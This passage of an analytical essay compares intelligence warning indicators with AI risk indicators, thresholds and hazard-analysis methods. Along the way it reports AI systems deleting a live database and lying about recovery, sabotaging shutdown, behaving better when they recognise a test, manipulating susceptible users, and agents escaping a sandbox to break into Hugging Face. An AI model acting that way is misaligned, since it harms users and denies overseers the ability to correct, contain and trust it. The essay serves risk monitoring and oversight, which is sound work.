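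Then the two governments reached a shaky political agreement. American analysts relaxed and put less stress in their reports on the Soviet ability to invade, although supplies were still moving and that ability was growing. The invasion began shortly before midnight on 20 August.

The agencies had reported clearly that the Soviet Union could invade but had put off judging whether it would, apparently hoping for more definite evidence. Some policymakers blamed the collectors for not providing it. Grabo thinks the collectors had done outstanding work and the analysts didn't believe what they were given. Many analysts had persuaded themselves that Moscow cared more about good relations with the United States than about its hold on Eastern Europe.

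This is good evidence that indicators can detect an invasion, but weaker evidence that the analysts should have predicted it. Grabo had spent her career defending the method, and she was writing after the event. Soviet leaders tried several kinds of political pressure first. If one had worked, the troops on the border would have been remembered as a successful threat, and anyone who had forecast an invasion would have looked wrong.

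Timing also makes warnings hard to score, because whether a warning counts as a false alarm depends on how long one waits for the event. Grabo cites a study of 162 military operations with planned start dates, of which about 44% started late and 5% early. In the autumn of 1969, American analysts forecast a North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos for eight weeks in a row. They still believed the warning after that, but dropped it because readers had begun to doubt them. The offensive came in mid-February, four months after the first forecast.

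The surprise in Czechoslovakia also changed what people would accept as evidence. Officials who had dismissed the signs of that invasion now worried that the Soviet Union would invade Romania, and one senior intelligence official wanted to assume the worst. There was almost no sign of a Soviet build-up on the Romanian border, and no invasion followed.

### Operation RYAN

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used indicators on a much larger scale. In May 1981 it launched Operation RYAN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear strike by the West. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes it as the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. Soviet leaders were especially worried about Pershing II missiles, which the United States was about to put in West Germany and which could reach Soviet territory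 in less than ten minutes.

*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, examines files on RYAN from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. In February 1983 Moscow told the KGB's London office what to watch, including likely evacuation sites, the amount of blood in blood banks, and the heads of churches and banks. A later catalogue had 292 indicators covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. It even included the White House car park. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the indicators, "to varying degree".

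The KGB had followed the first steps of Grabo's method but seems to have imagined the wrong adversary. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, notes that some of its indicators, such as stockpiling oil and mass slaughtering of cattle, reflected how the Soviet Union and its allies would prepare for war. He suspects that the KGB was also thinking of the German invasion of 1941. But a third of America's strategic nuclear forces were always on alert, and the rest could be ready soon afterwards, so a surprise strike might have needed few such preparations. The KGB most wanted an agent who could report the decision to attack, but it had none, so it relied on things its officers could see and count.

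It also covered only one route. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, repeatedly asked the Soviets to consider "other variants" of surprise, especially a war that grew out of a crisis in Central Europe, but they ignored him.

The files also do not show that anyone ranked the indicators or decided how many would amount to a warning. Nate Jones, a historian of the period, however, finds the full catalogue more rational than earlier accounts suggested. He points out that RYAN's watchers had discovered the two aircraft from which an American president would direct a nuclear war.

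A bigger flaw was how the reports were produced. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, called RYAN a "vicious circle". Moscow required its officers to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it, became alarmed by their reports, and asked for more. A hundred such reports could contain little more than Moscow's original fear. By September 1987 the monthly report on signs of a sudden nuclear attack was describing NATO's plans to eliminate some of its missiles, and the reporting continued until 1989.

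#### The dispute over Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its European offices urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases. There had been no such alert. The telegrams gave one possible explanation as the start of a countdown to a nuclear strike.

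Many historians have concluded that the world came close to nuclear war that week. Jones has written that the Soviets feared the exercise could be a real attack. In 1990 a presidential intelligence advisory board found that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger".

Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time and that Soviet and allied observers watched the exercise calmly. He traces most of the evidence for a near miss to Gordievsky's recollections, and finds that historians who have used Eastern European archives reach much less dramatic conclusions. Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, thought the most dangerous moment of the decade was the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner that September. A May 1984 American intelligence estimate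 also concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict.

President Reagan also seems to have had doubts. According to War on the Rocks (2021), his former national security adviser recalled that Reagan saw Gordievsky's reports in the context of a Soviet "war-scare" campaign in response to the new missiles and his hard line on defence. But the National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents that support Gordievsky's description of RYAN and show that worry about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. The Archive thinks the fear was both real and useful as propaganda.

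These findings conflict less than the books' titles suggest. Soviet leaders could be frightened of war in general without mistaking this exercise for the start of one. Miles has the better case on RYAN's role. In a Stasi record dated 7 November 1983, the day the exercise began, Kryuchkov says there were still no central decisions on how to deal with a surprise attack. KGB officers in London may well have been counting lights in windows by then, but Moscow had no working system for judging what they sent. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, so the question isn't settled.

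RYAN is therefore a poor test of whether indicators can detect an attack. No attack was coming, so the program could only give a false alarm or correctly give no warning.

Able Archer shows how one harmless event can produce several signs at once. In the wider series of exercises, 16,000 American troops flew to Europe under radio silence. During Able Archer, staff put on protective gear against chemical weapons and practised a new format for nuclear orders. RYAN's catalogue, which the KGB compiled a year later, lists all three kinds of activity, so an analyst checking against it would have found three matches with a single cause.

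### How often an alarm is right

How strongly those matches indicate danger depends on three quantities. The *base rate* is how often the danger is present overall. The *detection rate* is how often an indicator appears when the danger is present, and the *false alarm rate* is how often it appears when the danger is absent.

Suppose that a country is preparing an attack in 1% of months, that an indicator appears in 90% of those months, and that it also appears in 5% of the others. (These figures are invented.) In 10,000 months there are 100 dangerous ones, and the indicator appears in 90 of them. It also appears in 495 of the 9,900 quiet months. So there are 585 alarms, of which 90 are right, or about 15%. With $D$ for the danger and $A$ for the alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

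$$P(D \mid A) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15.$$

Most alarms are false even though the indicator is good, because quiet months are much more common. If attacks were ten times rarer, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. For a surprise nuclear strike, which has never happened, nobody knows the base rate to within a factor of ten.

A second indicator with the same rates can help a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that once we know whether an attack is coming, seeing one indicator doesn't make the other more or less likely. Both then appear in 81 of the dangerous months and only about 25 of the quiet ones, so an alarm based on both is right about 77% of the time. If the two indicators always occur together, the second adds nothing.

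| What the analyst sees | Dangerous months | Quiet months | How often the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two independent indicators | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two indicators, where half of the first one's false alarms also set off the second | 81 | 248 | 25% |
| Two indicators that always occur together | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The third row is probably the most realistic, and its result is much closer to the bottom row's than to the independent case's. An exercise can set off several military indicators, and a demand from headquarters can prompt several reports. Before adding up signs, an analyst should ask what harmless event could have caused all of them.

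Long lists also produce more false alarms. If each of the 226 indicators that the East Germans could cover had a 5% chance of appearing in a quiet month, about 11 would appear in an average one. Without a record of ordinary months, a reader in Moscow couldn't have known that a frightening report of 11 warning signs was normal.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If it raises the chance of attack from 1% to 15%, that would justify cancelling military leave, though perhaps not calling up the reserves.

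A wrong assumption about the route can make the absence of a sign seem more reassuring than it is. With the original figures, a month without the sign lowers the chance of an attack from 1% to about 0.1%. But if half of all attacks would come by a route that doesn't produce the sign, so that before those attacks it appears only as often as in quiet months, a month without it lowers the chance only to about 0.56%. An analyst who hasn't thought of the second route will still report 0.1%, about a fifth of the actual risk. Israel took this kind of false reassurance from Egypt's quiet airfields in 1973.

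Grabo describes attempts to apply Bayes' theorem to past crises. One study used the evidence available before the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. In mid-September the odds were more than three to one against the missiles being there, but about a week before the discovery they were even. In another study, the odds of a major Chinese intervention in Korea were three to one in favour by mid-November 1950, shortly before China's main offensive. Both results are encouraging, but the researchers knew how each crisis had ended. Grabo warns that such studies tend to leave out the irrelevant and false reports that analysts had to read at the time.

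She also suspects that the calculation could make deception more effective. An enemy who wants to mislead will plant several false signs that agree, and an analyst who treats them as independent will become more confident with each one. To avoid being deceived, the analyst would have to throw out a whole body of apparently reliable evidence, and the formula has no rule for when to do that.

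## Indicators of danger from AI systems

An army has to move troops and fuel before it attacks, so an analyst can list the signs in advance. It is less obvious what an AI system would have to do before people lost control of it. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposed seven signs. It kept the intelligence services' distinction between indicators (signs to watch for) and indications (evidence that a sign has appeared), and it counts behaviour in both experiments and real use as an indication. The institute based its proposal on four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two simulated crises.

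### Seven behaviours

The right-hand column shows whether each behaviour would count as a sign of danger only if the model were *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The Institute did not apply this test.

| Indicator | What it covers | Does it assume scheming? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of unintended goals behind an appearance of good behaviour | Yes, by definition |
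| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Mostly, though a model may also disable a shutdown script just to finish its task |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs | Partly: training can also reward confident wrong answers |
| Manipulation | Exploiting susceptible people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control | Partly |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond the allowed limits | No |
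| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal, which happened to give good results in training | No |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of good behaviour through updates, user feedback or unusual cases | No |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the indicator that depends least on how the danger arises. An observer can find an unexpected connection in a network log whether it was caused by a criminal's instruction, a scheming model or a badly configured test. But to recognise scheming, the observer has to know the model's actual goal.

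Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require concealment either. In one experiment the Institute describes, researchers trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. But nobody sees the wrong goal until the system fails in a new situation. The category is also very broad. The Institute includes the security flaws that researchers found in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files, and by that standard almost any software fault could qualify.

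All seven indicators concern the AI system. None of them measures the loss of control that the Institute also describes, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. A company could track the share of its AI agents' actions that a person still reviews, or how long it could operate with the agents switched off.

### The warning scale

The Institute combines the indicators into a scale from 0 to 5. The level rises as the behaviour moves from experiments into real use, becomes more common, combines with other indicators or does harm.

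| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different uses, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
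| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The paper leaves open which level applies today, and one of its cases shows how hard that would be to decide. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operators that they could not undo the deletion. The Institute finds deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. With three indicators, concealment and real harm, it fits much of the wording of Level 4, but it was an isolated incident, which suggests Level 2.

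In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. By that standard the case belongs at Level 3 or below, since the false statement delayed the recovery but didn't rule it out. The published scale doesn't make clear how many of a level's conditions must hold, or whether it applies to a single incident or the state of the world, so two careful analysts could easily end up two levels apart.

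#### What it would have shown before July 2026

The Institute reported in February that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, academic research and real use. Anyone applying the scale then could have argued for Level 3, a fair general warning five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the level would have been the same in March and June, and would not have singled out OpenAI.

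The more specific signs came in May, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission and left notes for one another. The internet access matches unauthorised resource acquisition, and the notes resemble the coordination between AI systems that the Institute lists under manipulation. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about either. Even an analyst with full access might have called them Level 1, because they happened in training and testing. Verma explains that the authors expected behaviours to appear first in research settings, then in products, and finally widely. The agents did their damage from a research setting, so the scale is wrong about timing, much as OpenAI's own threat models were.

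The Institute also doesn't require any response at any level, and it names nobody to decide when the level changes. It promised to later publish ways of reducing the risk.

Another objection is that every new model will set off these indicators. If a sign appears in dangerous and harmless models alike, observers can't use it to tell them apart. How often the sign appears is more informative. The Institute cites experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged it less often but did not stop. Repeating the same trial with each new model would show whether the rate was rising or falling. The Institute counts growing frequency towards Level 3, but it sets no baseline for measuring that growth.

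### Numbers paired with safeguards

Developers are meant to use *key risk indicators* to work out how much protection they need, which they can't do from a colour-coded level. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines these indicators as measurable signals that stand in for a risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test. Each is paired with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work, such as the number of times a month that users get round them. When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching threshold, and if it can't, development stops until it does.

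Both thresholds depend on a *risk tolerance*, the most risk that a developer or regulator will accept. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The developer then has to maintain a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

Any two of these quantities fix the third. Suppose that 100 criminals a year try to use a model for a very damaging attack, and that each would have a 0.2% chance of success without safeguards. That makes 0.2 successful attacks a year on average. To get this down to 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance a year, the safeguards have to stop 95% of the attempts. If a better model doubles each criminal's chance to 0.4%, they have to stop 97.5%. (These figures are invented.)

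The weak point is the model that converts a test score into a chance of harm. For example, Campos and colleagues would ask panels of experts which task an AI would have to complete before a criminal gang's chance of planting malicious software in a large company rose by ten percentage points. They concede that such links are still hard to establish. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the route the experts considered. If the developer's own test agents have a separate 2% chance a year of causing the same damage, the real risk is about 3%, three times the tolerance, even though both indicators stay within their limits.

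Campos and colleagues partly allow for this by asking testers to look for unforeseen risks during training and revise the risk model when they find one. They also suggest using real incidents as risk indicators after release. A count of serious break-ins involving AI depends much less on a correct theory of how break-ins happen, but it rises only after one has occurred.

AI companies have barely begun to do this in public. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies' frameworks below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk.

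#### Models that recognise a test

Most proposed risk indicators are test results, which mislead if a model behaves differently when tested. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models for deception. The models' written reasoning often showed that they had recognised a test. They acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested than when they were not.

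A model can also learn to manipulate susceptible users while treating everyone else properly. In another experiment the Institute cites, this happened even when only 2% of users were susceptible. At that rate, a test with 20 randomly chosen users would include no susceptible person about two times in three, since $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$.

A bad test result is therefore still a good reason to worry, but a good one is less reassuring. The experts who advised the Institute recommend continuous monitoring after release. That helps with models that can tell a test from real use, provided the monitoring also covers the developer's internal work, where the July 2026 agents were running.

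### A doubled pace of progress

An *aggregate indicator* measures something that would make many dangers worse at once, so nobody has to say which one will come first. Anthropic has an indicator of this kind in its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires that:

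- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The doubling is plausibly due in large part to AI doing research or engineering, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better methods each triple a model's effective scale in a normal year, together they increase it ninefold. Meeting the threshold would therefore take two years' growth, or roughly an 81-fold increase, in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

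Faster AI research could bring on all of Anthropic's other listed threats sooner, so the indicator is largely independent of the route by which harm arrives. For the same reason, it gives little idea of which safeguards to build.

The indicator is also hard to interpret, because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's own capability index rose faster with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, notes that the slope of such an index reflects the work that went into a model, not what the model will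 contribute to the next one. Mythos Preview's score was also less certain because most of the available benchmarks were too easy for it.

Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 after a dispute about what it should mean. The company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving overall progress constant. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

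#### METR's assessment

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February argument about automated research for overlooking a large acceleration before full automation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

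METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), where 1.0 is the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

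| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

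Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so only the company and the reviewers it invited could have seen this indicator in time.

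In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

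The word "expect" was useful here because a company that waited to observe two years' progress in one would get its warning after much of that progress had happened. But an expectation is a judgement, and outsiders can't easily tell when a company should have formed it. If the threshold was crossed by 15 July, the announcement came almost four months late, enough time at double the old pace for almost eight months' worth of progress.

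Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer to examine any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such capable models, but crossing the threshold doesn't oblige the company to stop. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have good safety measures and it has not yet matched them. It treats most of its other plans, such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, as public goals, not hard commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

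### Signs that an assumption has failed

A developer can also monitor the assumptions on which its safety depends. In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army, which had to plan for a world without the Soviet threat. The planner identifies the assumptions that justify each part of a plan. An assumption deserves attention if a plausible event could make it fail within the plan's lifetime and its failure would force a major change in the plan. For each of these assumptions, the planner chooses *signposts*, which are events or thresholds showing that the assumption may be failing. *Shaping actions* help to keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions* prepare for its failure.

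UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020, applies a similar idea to safety cases. A *safety performance indicator* attaches a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. Suppose a company claims that its cars pass too close to a pedestrian no more than once in a million kilometres. If they do so more often, the claim is false, even if nobody gets hurt, and the company has to correct the car or the safety case. Unlike a key risk indicator, which measures danger under the developer's assumptions about the world, a safety performance indicator can show that those assumptions are wrong.

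#### "Tests cannot affect outside systems"

OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on this assumption when they gave their models hacking tests. That assumption depends on several smaller ones, each of which can have its own sign of failure. The threshold is zero in every row except the last.

| Smaller assumption | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The test network has no way out | A harmless program, which the developer runs inside the network every hour, reaches an outside server | Disconnect the network and stop every test on it |
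| Agents in separate runs can't communicate | One run opens a file that another run created | Stop both runs and close the shared service |
| Agents have no working passwords for outside systems | An automatic search finds another company's login details in their files | Stop the run and warn the company |
| Partners isolate their tests equally well | A partner can't produce a recent result from the same hourly check | Don't start the run |
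| Somebody acts on warnings | An alert goes unanswered for 15 minutes | The run stops automatically |

A shaping action would be to build the tests on machines with no physical connection to anything else. A hedge would be to store the logs where no agent can alter them and to keep the phone numbers of other companies' security teams on hand.

Under these rules, OpenAI would have stopped its agents by 26 May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The rules would also have changed the 27 June decision to let the run continue, because OpenAI's staff would have had to check only whether separate runs could still communicate, and they plainly could. In Anthropic's case, the hourly program would have found the open connection before Claude did anything wrong. The program checks the network rather than the model, so a model can't defeat it by behaving well during tests.

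Such a table is easy to design after the incidents. It would not have helped at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and assumed it would stay within its permissions. That assumption is much harder to check with a simple program. A zero threshold also works only if the normal count is zero. If routine software updates keep connecting to outside servers, staff will learn to ignore the alarm, so the developer has to list the permitted connections first.

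Some dangers may come too fast for any warning. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that AI systems can act faster than people can respond, and that systems at its Level 4 might already be in wide use. A warning helps only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

where the last term is the time from the first sign to the harm. In the Hugging Face case that was more than six weeks, and OpenAI lost most of the time between noticing and deciding. If an agent needed only ten minutes, even a perfect alarm would fail if it had to wait for a manager. The automatic stop in the table removes the decision, at the price of some tests that end for nothing. Watching for an open connection also starts the clock earlier than watching for an attack. None of this helps when the first sign is the harm itself.

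The same approach can expose a bad argument that some condition is necessary for harm. If a developer believes that a sophisticated attack requires human direction, then every stage that an agent completes by itself is evidence against that belief, even inside a sandbox. The developer doesn't have to guess the target or the motive, but it must have written the belief down, and a list of assumptions can be as incomplete as a list of routes to harm. After each incident, investigators could record which assumption failed and whether it was already on the list. If half of the failed assumptions were missing from the list, the developer would have good reason to distrust the rest of its safety case.

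## Assessments that start from the outcome

Outcome-based assessment starts from a harm and works back to its causes. Most AI developers instead start from the model when they look for dangers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes threat modelling as mapping the pathways from a frontier model to severe outcomes, with a focus on people who might use the model to do harm.

For the insurer, the harm is that customers' medical histories are on the open internet. Just before that, either the files were somewhere outsiders could read them, or someone with access passed them on. We can describe both the harm and the step before it without mentioning hackers or AI. An assessor who starts from this description has to find out who holds copies and who can change a folder's settings, and so considers the clerk, the misplaced backup and the printing firm early.

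Fault trees and fishbone diagrams both work backwards in this way. A fishbone diagram puts the event at the fish's head and its possible causes along the bones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that earlier researchers thought fishbone diagrams were useful for AI risks with a lot of uncertainty, but poorly suited to risks that come from interactions, such as competition between developers.

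### Meta's outcomes and scenarios

Meta has organised its policy around outcomes since February 2025. In the first version, Meta (2025) named catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, then mapped the causes that could produce them. It used this map to write *threat scenarios*, each covering an essential part of the path to an outcome, and tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of them. Meta argued that thresholds based on outcomes are more durable than those based on capabilities, because the technology changes faster than the harms people want to prevent.

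The last step again depended on a list of routes. If a model did not uniquely enable the essential part, Meta concluded that the model "cannot be used to realize the catastrophic outcome". That conclusion holds only if every route to the outcome passes through the part Meta tested. The word "uniquely" was also a problem, because if two companies' models could each give a poisoner the missing help, neither would be unique, and on a literal reading neither would reach the threshold.

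Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that policy in April 2026, changed the test.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario | The model would "substantially contribute" to one, meaning that it is a material factor |
| First cyber outcome | An automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | A cyberattack that AI makes much easier or cheaper, and that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss |
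| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| At the High threshold | Do not release | Deploy with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| At the Critical threshold | Stop development | Continue only with safeguards that do the same |

The new test is better because a model no longer has to be the only source of help. The new cyber outcome is also closer to a real outcome, while the old one mostly described a route. But crossing a threshold now has milder consequences.

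The result still depends on which routes Meta lists. Meta includes an outcome only if it can identify a causal pathway to it and describe a scenario that it can simulate. It then tests for the abilities the scenario requires. In cybersecurity, it first gives the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" without running any realistic tests. Meta admits in a footnote that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario.

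Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows the policy in use. In July, Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached the High threshold for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. It added safeguards, rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model. It gave loss of control the same rating without relying on safeguards, because the model lacked the combination of abilities and tendencies that the listed scenarios require. This supports a conclusion about loss of control in general only to the extent that the list of scenarios is complete.

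Meta's treatment of loss of control is nevertheless the most promising part of the framework. Meta reasons that many routes to it would involve the failure of the same few controls, so it treats the loss of a control as the outcome and doesn't try to predict the disaster that might follow. It sets thresholds for losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and for losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It left a third loss, that of the ability to contain a model, for further research. Three months later, containment failed at OpenAI when its agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face.

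### How STPA searches a system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more thorough way to work backwards. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for industries such as aviation, where accidents can happen even when no part has broken. An analyst using STPA treats safety as a control problem and looks for ways the people and machines meant to keep a system within safe limits could fail to do so. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. For the insurer's backup agent, an analysis would go as follows.

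1. **Losses.** The analyst writes down what must not happen: customers' medical histories become public.
2. **Hazards.** These are states of the system that could lead to the loss. Here the hazard is that the files are in a place outsiders can read.
3. **Control structure.** The analyst draws who directs what, and what information comes back. The operations team gives the agent instructions and can suspend its access. The agent moves the files. A scan at one o'clock each morning looks for public folders and reports them to the team.
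4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each instruction in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. The table does this for "suspend the agent's access".
5. **Causal scenarios.** The analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The team leaves the agent running while it copies files into a public folder |
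| Someone takes it when it is not needed | The team suspends the agent halfway through a normal backup, which leaves an unencrypted copy in a temporary folder |
| It comes at the wrong time | The team suspends the agent after strangers have downloaded the files |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The team restores access before correcting the instruction that caused the mistake |

In the top row, the team might leave the agent running because the scan failed or because the report went to somebody on holiday. Less obviously, the printing firm might collect its letters from a folder that is public between two and four in the morning, while the agent's instructions are to save backups wherever there is room. If the agent picks that folder one night, the files are open to anyone for two hours, even though the agent followed its instructions, the scan correctly reported every folder that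 was public at one o'clock, and the team dealt with every report.

The fault tree drawn earlier for the insurer did not include this case. Its third route required the agent to make a mistake and the scan to miss it, and here neither happens. An analyst could add the case to the tree, but would have to think of it first. STPA makes an analyst more likely to think of it by directing attention to timing and to the links between parts.

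In an example from Barrett and colleagues, an operator tries to shut down an AI system, wrongly assuming it has the goals its designer intended. The system has other goals, and obeys instructions only when they don't interfere with those goals. Because the operator misunderstands the system, the shutdown command may have no effect or not last long enough. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent, since an AI system can act much faster than the people controlling it.

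The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods is encouraging but thin. Barrett and colleagues cite Leveson's 2012 book for non-AI cases in which STPA identified hazards that other common methods had missed. They also cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, which found that STPA could identify causes in an AI system that an unstructured analysis might miss. Leveson has an obvious interest in the method, and an unstructured analysis is easier to beat than a careful component-by-component one. Counting the extra hazards also doesn't show how many both methods missed, or whether the extra ones mattered.

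Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with alternatives, and they warn that no method of hazard analysis guarantees a complete list. An analyst can examine only the controls and connections in the diagram. To keep their study manageable, they left out people who deliberately subvert controls, as well as interactions among AI agents. An analysis with the same limits would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents built.

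### Putting a probability on the harm

An STPA lists hazards but doesn't estimate how likely they are. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the nuclear industry's method for estimating those likelihoods. Nuclear engineers can combine the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

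Their assessors therefore start with aspects of the system, including its abilities, knowledge and *affordances*, such as its tools and access. They trace cause and effect from these aspects to harms in society and back again. They then place each risk in a likelihood band and a severity band, each of which might span a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

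Giving a probability band is more honest than giving a precise figure that nobody could defend, but it can leave a decision open. Suppose a harm has three listed routes, and assessors put the probability of each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Together, the routes have a probability of roughly 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000 a year. If the developer will accept at most 1 in 1,000, the assessment hasn't settled whether to go ahead. Any allowance for unlisted routes would raise the whole range, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks.

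The acceptable level in that example is a *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability of a stated harm. Ziosi and colleagues give two established thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

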